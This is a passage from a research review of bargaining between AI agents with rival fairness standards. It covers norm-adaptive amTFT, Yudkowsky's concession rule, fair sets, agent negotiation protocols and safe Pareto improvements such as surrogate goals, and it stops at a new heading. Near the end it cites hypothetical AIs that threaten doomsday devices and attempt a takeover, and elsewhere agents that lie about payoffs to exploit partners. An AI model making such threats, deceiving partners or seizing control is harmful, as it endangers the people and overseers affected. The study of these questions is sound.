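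A *norm-adaptive policy* has at least two norms and a rule that selects one of them based on the history of play. Each norm must be selected after some possible history. The ordinary amTFT algorithm switches between cooperating and punishing, but it isn't norm-adaptive, because both behaviours belong to the same norm.

Stastny and colleagues built a norm-adaptive version of amTFT called amTFT(W), where W is a set of welfare functions. The agent starts with one function from W and then makes two checks in order.

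1. It checks whether its partner is merely following a different welfare function. If so, the agent draws a new function from W.
2. It checks whether its partner is defecting. If so, it punishes, as the original algorithm does.

The order matters because a move that serves another standard can also give the partner a short-term gain, which the original algorithm would punish.

In the concert game, suppose two flexible agents each draw B or S with equal probability and draw again after every mismatch. They match half the time, so on average they miss one concert before they settle. Half of these pairs settle on B and half on S. If one agent accepts only S, the flexible agent keeps drawing until it draws S. In the experiments, agents with overlapping sets came close to the Pareto frontier, and coordination failed only when their sets didn't overlap.

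The asymmetric Coin Game tests both checks because an agent in this game can gain by departing from its partner's standard. The table shows normalised scores, where 1 is the best possible result under at least one of the two welfare functions.

| | Column agent utilitarian | Column agent inequity-averse | Column agent accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row agent utilitarian** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
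| **Row agent inequity-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Row agent accepts both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The harmful pairing's score rose from 0.12 to 0.91 when the utilitarian agent was made flexible, and to 0.69 when its inequity-averse partner was made flexible instead. The utilitarian agent was probably the one punishing its partner for taking private coins. If so, the larger gain came from teaching the punisher to recognise another standard.

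Flexibility didn't help in every pairing. A utilitarian row agent scored 0.82 with a utilitarian partner but only 0.69 with a partner that accepted both functions. This comparison suggests that switching can lower scores, although Stastny and colleagues argue that adding functions to an agent's set should leave neither player worse off. The flexible agent may have started with the wrong function, or misread its partner and abandoned the right one.

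The first check can also let a selfish partner pass as sincere. If the inequity-averse standard allows a private coin every fifth round, a partner that takes one that often looks sincere whatever its motives. If it takes more, no function in W explains its behaviour and the second check detects a defection. In theory, the principal can therefore limit the loss by leaving out of W any standard whose outcome it couldn't accept. But if W contains few standards, the agent may punish a sincere partner whose standard isn't among them. In these experiments W had only two entries, which the experimenters wrote by hand.

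### Exploitability and robustness

An agent that will follow either standard ends up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. Stastny and colleagues call this a trade-off between robustness, meaning cooperation with a wide range of partners, and exploitability. Qian and colleagues see a similar tension in bargaining between people and language models, where an agent risks exploitation if it concedes too readily and rejection if it demands too much.

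The trade-off also arises between two flexible agents, because each can adjust its odds. If player 1 draws B 90% of the time and player 2 draws evenly, they still miss only one concert on average, but 90% of such pairs settle on B, which benefits player 1 at player 2's expense. If player 2 responds by drawing S 90% of the time, the pair is again equally likely to settle on either concert, but now misses between four and five concerts first. At 99% each, they miss about fifty. In a long game, a missed concert matters little compared with which concert the pair settles on, so both principals have a reason to keep raising the odds that their agent draws the concert they prefer.

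There is a general limit on how well agents can do without becoming exploitable. Let w and w′ be two welfare functions, and let π^w and π^w′ be pairs of policies that maximise them and are both equilibria. Player 1 plays its half of π^w, and player 2 plays its half of π^w′. Then

V₁(π₁^w, π₂^w′) ≤ V₁(π^w′) and V₂(π₁^w, π₂^w′) ≤ V₂(π^w).

If either inequality failed, a player would gain by deviating from the equilibrium its partner is following. Each player can therefore get at most what it would have got by adopting its partner's standard.

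When player 1 wants B and player 2 wants S, the ceiling is (2, 1). A pair of unexploitable agents with these two standards therefore can't reach the frontier, where the payoffs always total at least 4. The ceiling is still higher than the (0, 0) that ordinary amTFT agents get, and the (4/3, 2/3) that agents get if they randomise and ignore each other. Stastny and colleagues note that agents that can coordinate on a common policy may be able to reach the ceiling. Some proposals deliberately accept such deals below the frontier.

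Stastny and colleagues state the ceiling as the smaller of a player's payoffs under the two standards. The equilibrium condition alone implies this only when each player insists on the standard it prefers. If player 1 insists on S and player 2 on B, the inequalities limit their payoffs to 4 and 2, which are the most they could get anyway. Generous agents can therefore be flexible without becoming exploitable. Player 1 can safely follow its partner to B, because its partner would lose a point by luring it there from S. The agents only need to avoid both switching standards at once.

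The ceiling doesn't apply to flexible agents such as amTFT(W), whose average of (3, 1.5) is above it. Their policies aren't an equilibrium, since either principal could do better by replacing its agent with a stubborn one. A principal might accept this risk because, if player 1's partner will insist on S whatever happens, a flexible player 1 gets 2 and a stubborn one gets nothing. The main drawback of flexibility is that other principals may learn of it and build stubborn agents in response.

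Agents can avoid both problems if they share a *higher-order norm*, which Stastny and colleagues define as a norm whose compliant policies are themselves norm-adaptive. For example, two principals might agree that when their agents' standards conflict, the agents will choose a standard each night by tossing a public coin, and each will punish a partner that ignores the result. Both agents then follow the same equilibrium, and a stubborn agent counts as a defector. In the concert game, patient players could sustain the resulting payoffs of (3, 1.5), because each gets more than it could secure alone.

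But agents can also hold different higher-order norms. One might resolve conflicts between standards with a coin toss, while another follows whichever standard is better for the worse-off player. Agreement may still be easier at this level if the procedure covers many future games, because a principal that doesn't know whether its agent will usually be player 1 or player 2 has less reason to prefer a procedure that favors either one.

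### Protocols for agents already in use

Companies now have common standards for connecting agents, but these standards don't address how to split gains. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations have adopted Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google announced in 2025 for agents to find one another, delegate tasks and negotiate. A2A specifies how messages travel and what state a task is in, but it doesn't require a deal to be efficient or fair. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that whatever habits language models have could therefore become standard practice.

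One proposal would add negotiation rules to A2A. In its alternating-offers format, each offer states the share of each item the sender wants, and a program checks the message before passing it on. The format is meant to restrict which moves are legal while leaving each agent free to decide how much to concede.

One of the proposed rules could nevertheless affect the split. It requires the shares that the two agents claim in their most recent offers to add up to no more than the whole. Taken literally, this means that if one agent opens by claiming 90% of an item, the program will reject any reply in which its partner claims more than 10%. The rule would then favor whichever agent makes the first large demand.

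Albayaydh and Zhao tested the format on two small language models from Meta, with 30 negotiations per condition. In each negotiation, two agents divided 100 units of item A and 100 units of item B. One agent valued A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite values. Each agent gets 150 points if they split both items evenly, and 200 if each takes all of the item it prefers.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
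|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 75.3% | 76.1% |
| Fixed format | 75.8% | 83.5% |
| Fixed format with checks | 78.2% | 82.8% |

The table gives the total payoff in successful negotiations as a share of the maximum. An even split of both items scores 75%, so free conversation was barely better on average. The fixed format helped the larger model more, and every negotiation in that format ended in a deal.

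These results concern finding gains and don't show whether a protocol can settle a dispute over how to share them. The best outcome in this task has the largest total and is perfectly equal, so all four standard welfare functions select it. The researchers also planned a task in which three agents would divide work subject to a fairness test. One of 24 attempts succeeded, and the researchers suspect that flaws in their set-up partly caused the failures.

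Their auction experiment shows that some language models fail to find the best strategy, which is a problem for mechanisms that rely on agents finding it. Three agents bid for an item under rules that make it best for them to bid their true valuation, whatever the others do. When its agent had the highest valuation, Llama 4 Scout bid exactly that amount in all 30 auctions, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one. The averaging mechanism also has a best announcement for each player, but a language model might not make it.

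Another proposal is to enforce fairness while the agents negotiate. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) argues that training signals alone can't reliably produce fair splits, and that a separate mechanism must constrain the deals an agent proposes. It cites evidence that training a negotiator to maximise its own reward destroyed the symmetry between the two sides. But it also cites work in which a better training curriculum recovered nearly symmetric outcomes, so the evidence against relying on training alone is mixed. Constraints could help principals who have agreed on a standard make sure their agents follow it, but principals who disagree would impose different constraints.

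Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to deliberate about which principles to use, for example by discussing the conditions that characterise different bargaining rules. In the concert game, two agents that agreed to treat the players symmetrically, choose an efficient outcome and ignore the units of payoff would have to choose (3, 1.5). An agent that knew its role could work out in advance which conditions favoured its principal and argue for them, so an agent open to persuasion could again be exploitable.

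No experiment described here has tested such deliberation between agents with rival standards. The closest is *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, which pairs a model that has an ethical framework with one that has either no assigned framework or instructions to favour people by traits such as race or age over clinical need. Resisting a prejudiced partner is useful, but it doesn't settle a disagreement between two defensible standards.

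## Accepting some unfair deals without rewarding skewed demands

An agent that adapts to any standard encourages other principals to build stubborn agents, but one that never adapts gets nothing from a partner with a rival standard. An agent can instead accept some deals it considers unfair, as long as its partner gains nothing by asking for them. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed such a rule in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). The case for and against the rule rests on arguments and small worked examples rather than experiments with trained agents.

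### Deals that cost both sides

In Yudkowsky's example, two agents play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They can read each other's source code, which lets them make binding agreements. In each round, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Over four rounds, each agent gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect.

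Suppose the partner offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, provided that the agent always cooperates. The agent would score 9, one point more than with no deal, and the partner would score 14. Yudkowsky argues that the agent should still refuse. If it accepted, any partner that could read its code would offer only this deal.

The harder case is a partner that sincerely thinks (11, 13) is fair, while the agent thinks (12, 12) is. (The numbers are only illustrative, since under the game's payoffs the partner could get at most 12.67 if the agent got 11.) If the agent accepts (11, 13), the partner gains a point from its view of fairness, which gives other agents a reason to adopt that view or pretend to hold it.

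Accepting (10, 11) creates no such incentive. The partner gets 11 but would have got 12 by agreeing to the agent's idea of fairness, so a selfish agent would gain nothing by imitating the partner. The partner can accept for the same reason, since the agent gets 10 rather than the 11 it should have had by the partner's standard. Both do better than the 8 they would get without a deal.

The rule is therefore that an agent accepts less than its fair share only if its partner also gets less than it would in the deal the agent considers fair. The agent doesn't have to judge whether its partner is sincere, which is useful because sincere and selfish partners often behave the same way.

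To apply the rule, each side prepares a list of deals that starts with its fair point and gets steadily worse for both. In Yudkowsky's example, the list is (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), so the partner loses half a point for every point the agent gives up. The sides settle on a deal that is on both lists, or make no deal if the lists have none in common.

We call that ratio the penalty, t. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent accepts a deal (x, y) below its fair point if y ≤ 12 − t(12 − x), and the partner accepts if x ≤ 11 − t(13 − y). In the best deal that satisfies both conditions, each side gets 1/(1 − t) points less than its own claim.

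| Penalty t | Agent gets | Partner gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 10.89 | 11.89 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 11 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 9 |

A penalty of one half gives Yudkowsky's (10, 11). With a penalty above 0.75, the agent would do better without a deal. The result also depends on the size of the disagreement. If the claims are d points apart and the penalty is t, each side falls short by d/(1 − t), so with a penalty of one half, the agents can't reach a deal once their claims are more than 2 points apart.

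### Giving each side what its partner thinks fair

The top row of the table comes from a reply to Yudkowsky by a commenter named Stuart, probably the researcher Stuart Armstrong. In his version, each side receives what the other thinks is fair for it. The partner thinks the agent should have 11 and the agent thinks the partner should have 12, so the outcome is (11, 12). Both sides prefer this to (10, 11), and neither can raise its own payoff by changing its claim, because its claim affects only what the other side gets.

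Another commenter objected that this leaves each side indifferent to the other's payoff. The partner gets 12 whether it says the agent deserves 11 or 8.5. The commenter imagined "pirates", agents that choose whichever of two equally good outcomes is worse for everyone else, so a pirate would say 8.5. Any penalty for that claim, however small, would lower the pirate's own payoff. Deterring an agent that actually enjoys its partner's losses would take a penalty large enough to outweigh the enjoyment.

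Since each side can freely make claims about what is fair, it can also use them as threats. It can announce that it will lower its estimate of the other's fair share unless the other raises its estimate in return. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post didn't resolve this problem, and one thought every bargaining system had the same weakness. Since (11, 12) is below the Pareto frontier, the two sides also have a reason to keep negotiating over the remaining gains, and they can threaten each other in those negotiations too.

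The best penalty depends on whom the agent expects to meet. A heavy penalty gives selfish partners a stronger reason to accept the agent's view of fairness, but it wastes more value when two sincere agents disagree.

In the asymmetric concert game, a utilitarian player 1 considers (4, 1) fair and an egalitarian player 2 considers (2, 2) fair. If they share a public random number, Stuart's version gives them (2, 1), which is the most that unexploitable agents with these two standards can get.

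This leaves little room for a penalty. If both players set t at 0.1, player 1 gets about 1.88 and player 2 about 0.79. At 0.2, player 2 would get 0.54, less than the 2/3 it can secure by randomising and ignoring its partner.

If the players hold each other's standards instead, each finds the other's proposal generous. The rule then allows both concerts and doesn't help the players choose between them.

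### Fair sets

Scott Garrabrant and three collaborators turned the idea into a formal procedure in *Cooperative Oracles* (2017). Each player has a *fair set*, the set of all outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. This can include outcomes that are unfair in the player's favour, since a player may be happy to exploit others. The procedure picks an outcome that is Pareto optimal among those in every player's fair set.

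The procedure would fail if the fair sets didn't overlap, so Garrabrant restricts which sets are allowed. Let r be an outcome, described by the probabilities with which each player chooses its actions, and let rᵢ be player i's part of it. Player i needs a rule fᵢ that takes any outcome r and returns the choices that player i would regard as not being exploited. Its fair set consists of the outcomes in which its actual choice is among them:

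Fᵢ = {r : rᵢ ∈ fᵢ(r)}

The rule must always return at least one choice, which means that whatever the others do, a player has some way to respond without feeling exploited. Any mixture of acceptable choices must also be acceptable, and the acceptable choices must not change abruptly as r changes (formally, fᵢ must have a closed graph).

These are the conditions of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Combining all the players' rules gives a rule for whole outcomes, and by the theorem some outcome r is among the outcomes that the combined rule returns for r. Each player's choice in r is acceptable to that player, so r belongs to every fair set. The overlap of the fair sets is closed and bounded, so it contains a best outcome for player 1. If there are several, the procedure can choose the best of those for player 2, and so on. The result is Pareto optimal within the overlap.

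One of Garrabrant's examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q. The payoffs are U₁ = 2q − p and U₂ = 2p − q, so both get 1 if they always cooperate. But each player thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. Each therefore claims 1.1 for itself (2 − 0.9) and allows the other 0.8 (1.8 − 1).

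Both players apply a penalty of 0.1. Player 1 accepts an outcome if

0.8 − U₂ ≥ 0.1 × (1.1 − U₁).

Substituting the payoffs and solving for p gives

p ≤ (40q + 23)/70.

Player 2's condition is the same with p and q exchanged. The best outcome that meets both conditions has p = q, so 70p = 40p + 23 and p = 23/30, or about 0.77. When both players cooperate with the same probability, each player's payoff equals that probability, so both get about 0.77 instead of 1. Without a penalty, each would get the 0.8 that the other allows it, so most of the loss comes from the disagreement itself, and the penalty lowers each player's payoff by only about 0.03.

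The theorem guarantees an outcome that nobody considers exploitative, but that outcome can be bad. If each player insists on cooperating at most half as often as the other, their fair sets meet Garrabrant's conditions but overlap only where neither player ever cooperates.

The procedure can also leave more than one outcome to choose from. In another example, player 2 always cooperates and considers that fair, while player 1's only condition is that it not cooperate more often than player 2. Every outcome in which player 2 always cooperates is then acceptable to both and Pareto optimal within the overlap. The procedure picks one of these arbitrarily, so it could pick the one in which player 1 never cooperates.

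### Rejecting at random

An agent can get a similar effect by accepting an unfair offer with a probability low enough that the proposer expects to gain no more than from a fair offer. This doesn't require searching for deals that are slightly worse for both sides.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, describes this for a proposer and a responder who divide $10. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair. If it rejected every lower offer, it would get nothing from a proposer who sincerely thought the fair amount was $4.99. If it accepted every offer, a proposer who could predict this would offer very little. Yudkowsky suggests accepting an offer of q dollars below $5 with probability

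p = (5/(10 − q))^1.01.

Without the exponent, the proposer would expect exactly $5 from any low offer. The exponent lowers this slightly, and by more as the offer gets worse. The responder accepts an offer of $4 with a probability of just under 5/6, or about 83%, so the proposer expects about $4.98 and the responder about $3.32. On average, the responder gives up about a sixth of the offer to remove the proposer's incentive to make low offers.

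In the 2013 discussion, a commenter had come close to this idea by suggesting that the agent accept (11, 13) 80% of the time. The partner would then average 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as in the deal the agent considers fair, and the agent would average 10.4. If the agent accepted slightly less often, the partner would strictly prefer the fair deal.

Player 1 gives up more in the concert game. If player 2 will only go to S, a utilitarian player 1 should join it on slightly less than half the nights, so that player 2 averages just under the 1 point it would get at B. Player 1 also averages just under 1, compared with 2 if it always gave in. The acceptance probability has to be this low because player 2 gets twice as much at S as at B.

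People seem to punish low offers more than Yudkowsky's formula requires. In the figures he cites, responders accepted 79% of $4 offers, 45% of $3 offers and 20% of $1 offers, so proposers averaged $4.74, $3.15 and $1.80. He suggests that harsher punishment could make sense if some responders are too lenient. Suppose most responders accept $3 offers 70% of the time, which gives proposers an average of $4.90, but a few accept them 90% of the time, which gives $6.30. If more than 1 responder in 14 is lenient, proposers earn more by offering everyone $3 than by offering $5. If the stricter responders accepted only 60% of $3 offers, more than about 38% of responders would have to be lenient for proposers to earn more that way.

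Random rejection is riskier where a breakdown is disastrous. In one game of Chicken, a crash costs each driver 100 points, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and a fair coin toss over who swerves gives each an average of 2. An agent can swerve 97% of the time and still make going straight worse than the coin toss for the other driver, who would average 1.85. But if the other driver goes straight anyway, the two will crash 3% of the time. The agent has to accept that risk, because the policy won't deter anyone if the agent always swerves in the end.

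### An agreed starting point

Yudkowsky assumes that the agent already has a fair point, and calls the method for finding it "magical". He allows the two sides to have different fair points, but their losses grow with the distance between their claims. With a positive penalty, a side that exaggerates its claim lowers its own payoff as well as its partner's. Agents that expect to meet others using the rule therefore have some reason to choose a point that others would also consider fair, although they still need a way to find it.

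The ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction, is one attempt to supply it. It starts from two extremes, in which one side or the other has the initiative and takes as much as it can without driving the other away, and then splits the gains from compromising between them. In a bargaining problem, neither side does worse than if they had tossed a coin over who gets their favourite outcome. In the concert game, that coin toss gives (3, 1.5), which is already on the frontier, so the ROSE value must also be (3, 1.5).

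The ROSE value is therefore another candidate standard. In this game it gives the same answer as the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, and an egalitarian principal could reject it for the same reasons. Some games also have several ROSE points. One attraction of ROSE is that a side can't increase its share merely by acquiring the power to destroy the other's payoff whatever the other does. But it can still gain from the power to destroy that payoff only when the other responds in ways it dislikes. Safe Pareto improvements, by contrast, don't require agreement on what is fair, according to a 2026 agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation.

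Yudkowsky asked whether economists already knew his rule. Meta-bargaining is the most similar of the theories described here, but it sets different limits. In van Damme's procedure, a player's own bargaining rule limits what that player can get, while in Stuart's version the partner's idea of fairness sets the limit.

### Known payoffs

The agent compares what its partner gets with what that partner would have got in the fair deal, so the rule doesn't require comparing one side's payoffs with the other's. Changing the units of the partner's payoffs changes the size of the penalty but not whether there is one. However, the agent has to know those payoffs, and the partner may lie about them.

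If player 2 exaggerates its enjoyment of Stravinsky enough, a utilitarian player 1 will go to S willingly. Player 2 never disputes player 1's standard, so player 1 has no reason under the rule to impose a penalty.

Yudkowsky developed his approach partly in response to Armstrong's proof that efficient bargaining systems reward lying. *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) says the result covers any system that always reaches the Pareto frontier, given a few other assumptions. Accepting some inefficiency removes the reward for lying about fairness, but not necessarily for lying about payoffs. According to *Lying in negotiations*, a liar who knows an honest partner's payoffs can choose freely among the outcomes the system allows, and giving up efficiency doesn't by itself prevent this.

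The partner's other opportunities also matter. Yudkowsky gives the example of a seller who thinks a buyer's price is too low and offers half as many paperclips at that price. This leaves the buyer worse off than the fair deal would, unless it can get the same offer from another seller. In that case, it gets all the paperclips it wanted at the lower price and so gains from its low offer.

### Credible policies and partners that opt out

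A policy can discourage skewed demands only if the partner knows about it and responds to it. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher on conflict between AI systems, argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that this requirement is the main weakness of Yudkowsky's procedure. He accepts that the procedure avoids a breakdown without rewarding larger demands if both sides agree to use it, but a partner may prefer not to take part.

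DiGiovanni imagines an AI called Friendly, which shares human values, and one called Clippy, which doesn't. Clippy doesn't mind conflict very much, and it expects Friendly to back down if there is no procedure. It also thinks Friendly would demand more if both joined the procedure, because Friendly would no longer have to fear a damaging conflict, so Clippy stays out.

In the concert game, whether each player should insist depends on how likely it thinks the other is to give in. Player 2 gets 1 by joining Stuart's version of the procedure. If it insists on S, it gets 2 when player 1 gives in and nothing otherwise, so insisting is better if it thinks player 1 will give in more than half the time. Player 1 gets 2 by joining and 4 if it insists on B and player 2 gives in, so its threshold is also one half. If each thinks the other will give in more than half the time, both insist and get nothing.

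Friendly could promise not to demand more when Clippy takes part. To trust the promise, Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had stayed out. DiGiovanni thinks this promise may be harder to prove than other commitments, because it concerns how Friendly would have behaved with different beliefs.

Agents can still clash when their source code is readable, because an agent may not want to read its partner's code before committing. DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* describes two agents, Alice and Bob, who choose programs to bargain for them. If Bob reads Alice's program first, he can avoid a clash by adjusting his demands. But Alice can anticipate this and write a program that demands more from anyone who has read it. She can also demand more from a program that automatically lowers its demands after a clash. Bob may therefore prefer to commit without reading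 her program and risk a breakdown.

Yudkowsky's rule gives a partial answer, because a side that receives a concession under it always gets less than it would from the fair deal. If Alice knows that Bob follows the rule and chooses her program in response, she gains nothing by demanding more. But if she has already committed herself without looking at his policy, it can't influence her, and Bob loses out by rejecting her demand. DiGiovanni objects that Alice has the same reason as Bob to want her policy to be the fixed one. Neither can assume that the other will adapt.

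### More than two players

With two players, reducing the partner's payoff affects only the player whose demand caused the dispute, but with three, penalizing one player's greed could also hurt another who asked for nothing unusual. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked whether an agent should accept deals in which some players get more than is fair at the expense of others. The rule as stated doesn't cover this case.

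The fair-set procedure applies to any number of players, but adding one can make it much less useful. A later *Cooperative Oracles* post adds a spectator to a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players insist on cooperating equally often. The spectator can't do anything, and its payoff is the negative of the other two players' total. Any change that raises their total lowers the spectator's payoff, so every outcome is Pareto optimal. The original procedure could then select mutual defection, although the two original players would both prefer mutual cooperation. The post generalises the definition of an optimal outcome to handle players like the spectator.

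Some meta-bargaining results extend to larger groups. Trockel (2002) shows this for the Nash rule in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*. But Trockel's mechanism is different from Yudkowsky's, and it doesn't show how Yudkowsky's penalties should work when several players disagree about what is fair.

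## Limiting the loss when no standard is agreed

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in April 2026, gives an example in which two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource. Each can check the other's commitment only after a delay, so by the time they learn that the demands are incompatible, neither can back down. An escape clause wouldn't necessarily help, because a partner that saw it could demand more.

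The agenda takes such clashes as given and looks for ways to make them cheaper. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. If f turns a pair of strategies p into a new pair f(p), then f is safe if

uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p) for each party i and every p.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. The condition covers every p, so the parties don't have to predict how they would have bargained.

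### Simulated conflict

In a simulated conflict, the parties make the same demands as before. If the demands are compatible, they carry out the deal. If not, they work out how a real conflict would have ended and honour that result without fighting.

Suppose a resource is worth 100, each side would win a war half the time, and fighting would do 20 in damage to each side. A war then leaves each with 30 on average, while a coin toss for the resource leaves each with 50. If one side would win 70% of the time, a lottery that gives it a 70% chance of the resource still leaves each side 20 better off on average than war.

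The two sides have to agree on the odds, or on a simulation that both trust, but unlike under the classic bargaining solutions, neither has to accept that the other's 60% is fair. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent.

The improved outcome can still be very bad. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, one AI demands half the influence over a successor's values, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. In the improved outcome, both attempt a takeover without doomsday devices.

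### Surrogate goals

Another kind of improvement, the *surrogate goal*, redirects threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, who has handed some business decisions to an AI agent. Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless Bob leaves the local market.

1. Bob makes his agent care about Alice burning $100 as much as it cares about her spending $100 on the advertisements.
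2. Alice can now threaten to burn $100, and the agent is as likely to give in as before.
3. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she loses the same $100, but Bob's business is unharmed.

Alice's chances haven't changed, so she has no reason to object, but also no reason to switch threats. DiGiovanni's version therefore makes the new goal count for slightly more. If a threat to burn $100 works as well as a threat to spend $105 on advertisements, Alice prefers the harmless threat. Bob never has to judge whether her demand is fair or how likely she is to make it. He would have to estimate that likelihood if he paid her in advance to leave him alone.

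Reciprocal agents also rely on threats, since they punish defection. If a partner had a surrogate goal, they could punish that partner in some harmless way. This wouldn't help in the concert game, where the players lose by going to different concerts rather than through a separate punishment.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can adopt a surrogate goal. They built 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. A successful method makes the model give in to the money-burning threat as often as it originally gave in to the ordinary one, and changes nothing else.

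The simplest method was a prompt explaining the surrogate goal. Another was to fine-tune GPT-3.5 on responses to ordinary threats, so that it would treat surrogate threats the same way. The third method used separate calls to the model. One call detected a surrogate threat, the next translated it into an ordinary one, and the last responded to the translation, with no mention of surrogate goals in its input.

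Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, the three-step method came close, and the prompt did much worse. The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats. In these, the three-step method changed behaviour by roughly 1% to 5%, fine-tuning by about 9%, and the prompt by a little over 5% when the models could reason step by step and more than 10% when they couldn't. Overall, the researchers favour the three-step method.

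The experiment used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which newer models have long overtaken, and the models could only give in or refuse. In preliminary tests, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones, so the researchers had to instruct them not to. The experiment also had no threatening agent, so it doesn't show whether a real one would believe in the surrogate goal and switch threats.

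### Programs that renegotiate

An improvement that benefits everyone can still fail if no individual has a reason to adopt it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies this problem for players who submit computer programs. Each program reads the other's code and then chooses a move.

Readable code alone doesn't prevent clashes. A player that expects its partner's program to back down does best to submit one that always insists, and both players may reason this way.

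A *renegotiation program* adds a procedure to whatever program the player would otherwise have used, which is called the default.

1. It checks whether the partner's program also renegotiates. If not, it plays its default.
2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, they carry it out.
4. Otherwise, both play their defaults.

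The players may propose different safe Pareto improvements, which brings back the original bargaining problem. This is called the *selection problem*. DiGiovanni and colleagues address it by having each program output a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the partner's program. If the sets overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. The players still need to use the same rule, but their interests don't conflict over which one, because they can offset any change in the rule by changing their sets.

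The main result concerns what each set should contain. Each player has a least preferred outcome on the Pareto frontier, and the payoffs from these outcomes together form a floor:

floorᵢ = the lowest uᵢ(a) among all efficient outcomes a.

In the asymmetric concert game, player 1's worst efficient outcome is S, where it gets 2, and player 2's is B, where it gets 1. The floor is therefore (2, 1).

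When the defaults clash at (0, 0), player 1 adds to its set every outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1 and itself at least 2, from (2, 1) to (4, 1). Player 2 adds every outcome that gives player 1 exactly 2 and itself at least 1, from (2, 1) to (2, 2). The only outcome both players add is (2, 1). They can reach it with a lottery that gives equal chances to attending one concert together, attending the other together, and going to different concerts.

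Each player now gets what it would have got by conceding completely. Player 2 could offer the even split of (3, 1.5) after a clash, but player 1 would then get 3 by clashing and only 2 by following player 2 to S. With the floor, player 1 gets 2 whether it clashes or follows. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that the players can't guarantee more than the floor in general, because under some beliefs they have no incentive to go beyond it, even if they can renegotiate repeatedly.

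Yudkowsky's rule can also lead to (2, 1) in this game, but the 2024 paper adds an argument that each player would choose the procedure individually. Adding outcomes changes nothing if the partner doesn't accept them, and if it does, the result is at least as good for the player who added them. Each player can be quite wrong about what the other will demand, so they don't need a common prior.

Players must be certain that a partner who won't renegotiate treats a renegotiation program just as it would treat that program's default, and that a partner who does renegotiate won't respond to the added outcomes by removing others from its own set. The theorem also assumes that players know each other's payoffs, can use lotteries, and offer additional outcomes whenever doing so doesn't make them worse off.

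DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda acknowledges a flaw in the case for the second belief. The published program offers the floor payoff to any partner that uses the same kind of procedure, so the partner has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. Suppose player 2 could settle for 1.5 or hold out for 2. If player 2 would get 0 on failure, holding out is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above three quarters, but with a floor payoff of 1, a chance above one half is enough. DiGiovanni thinks making the offer conditional on the partner's restraint would fix this, but hasn't yet confirmed it formally.

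### Raised demands and partners who stay out

Making conflict less harmful can also lead the players to demand more, as in the example of Friendly and Clippy. Without a floor, player 2 should insist on S only if it thinks player 1 will choose S more than a third of the time. With the floor, player 2 gets at least 1 by insisting and exactly 1 by choosing B, so it loses nothing by insisting.

Suppose player 1 expects player 2 to choose B 80% of the time. Choosing B then gives player 1 an expected payoff of 3.2 without a floor and 3.6 with one, if player 2's behaviour doesn't change. If the floor makes player 2 insist every time, player 1 gets only 2 and would rather have no floor.

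The agenda's proposed answer is *participation independence*. An agent satisfies it if it makes the same demands whether or not its partner takes part in the improvement. The partner then can't weaken its own bargaining position by taking part. Renegotiation programs meet this condition when the players choose them simultaneously, because each program makes its default demand either way.

But player 2 could still choose a tougher default because it expects most partners to take part. DiGiovanni considers a stricter condition, *foreknowledge independence*, under which an agent makes the demands it would have made if it had known in advance that its partner would stay out. An agent that demands 60% from everyone, but would have demanded 50% if it had known its partner would stay out, satisfies the first condition but not this one. The stricter condition protects partners who stay out, since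 they would otherwise face tougher demands without the floor. Researchers haven't settled whether it is necessary.

A partner might also decline to adopt safe Pareto improvements itself and bargain harder against agents known to accept them. An agent can respond by withholding its fallback from such partners, which works if partners study each other's programs closely. But a partner that fears being exploited if it looks too closely might check only whether an agent uses safe Pareto improvements, and demand more if it does.

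The existing proofs also assume that the agents commit simultaneously. An agent that commits first might influence its partner's commitment, which would change both sides' incentives. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument holds without this assumption, but that work needs more checking.

### Commitments made too early

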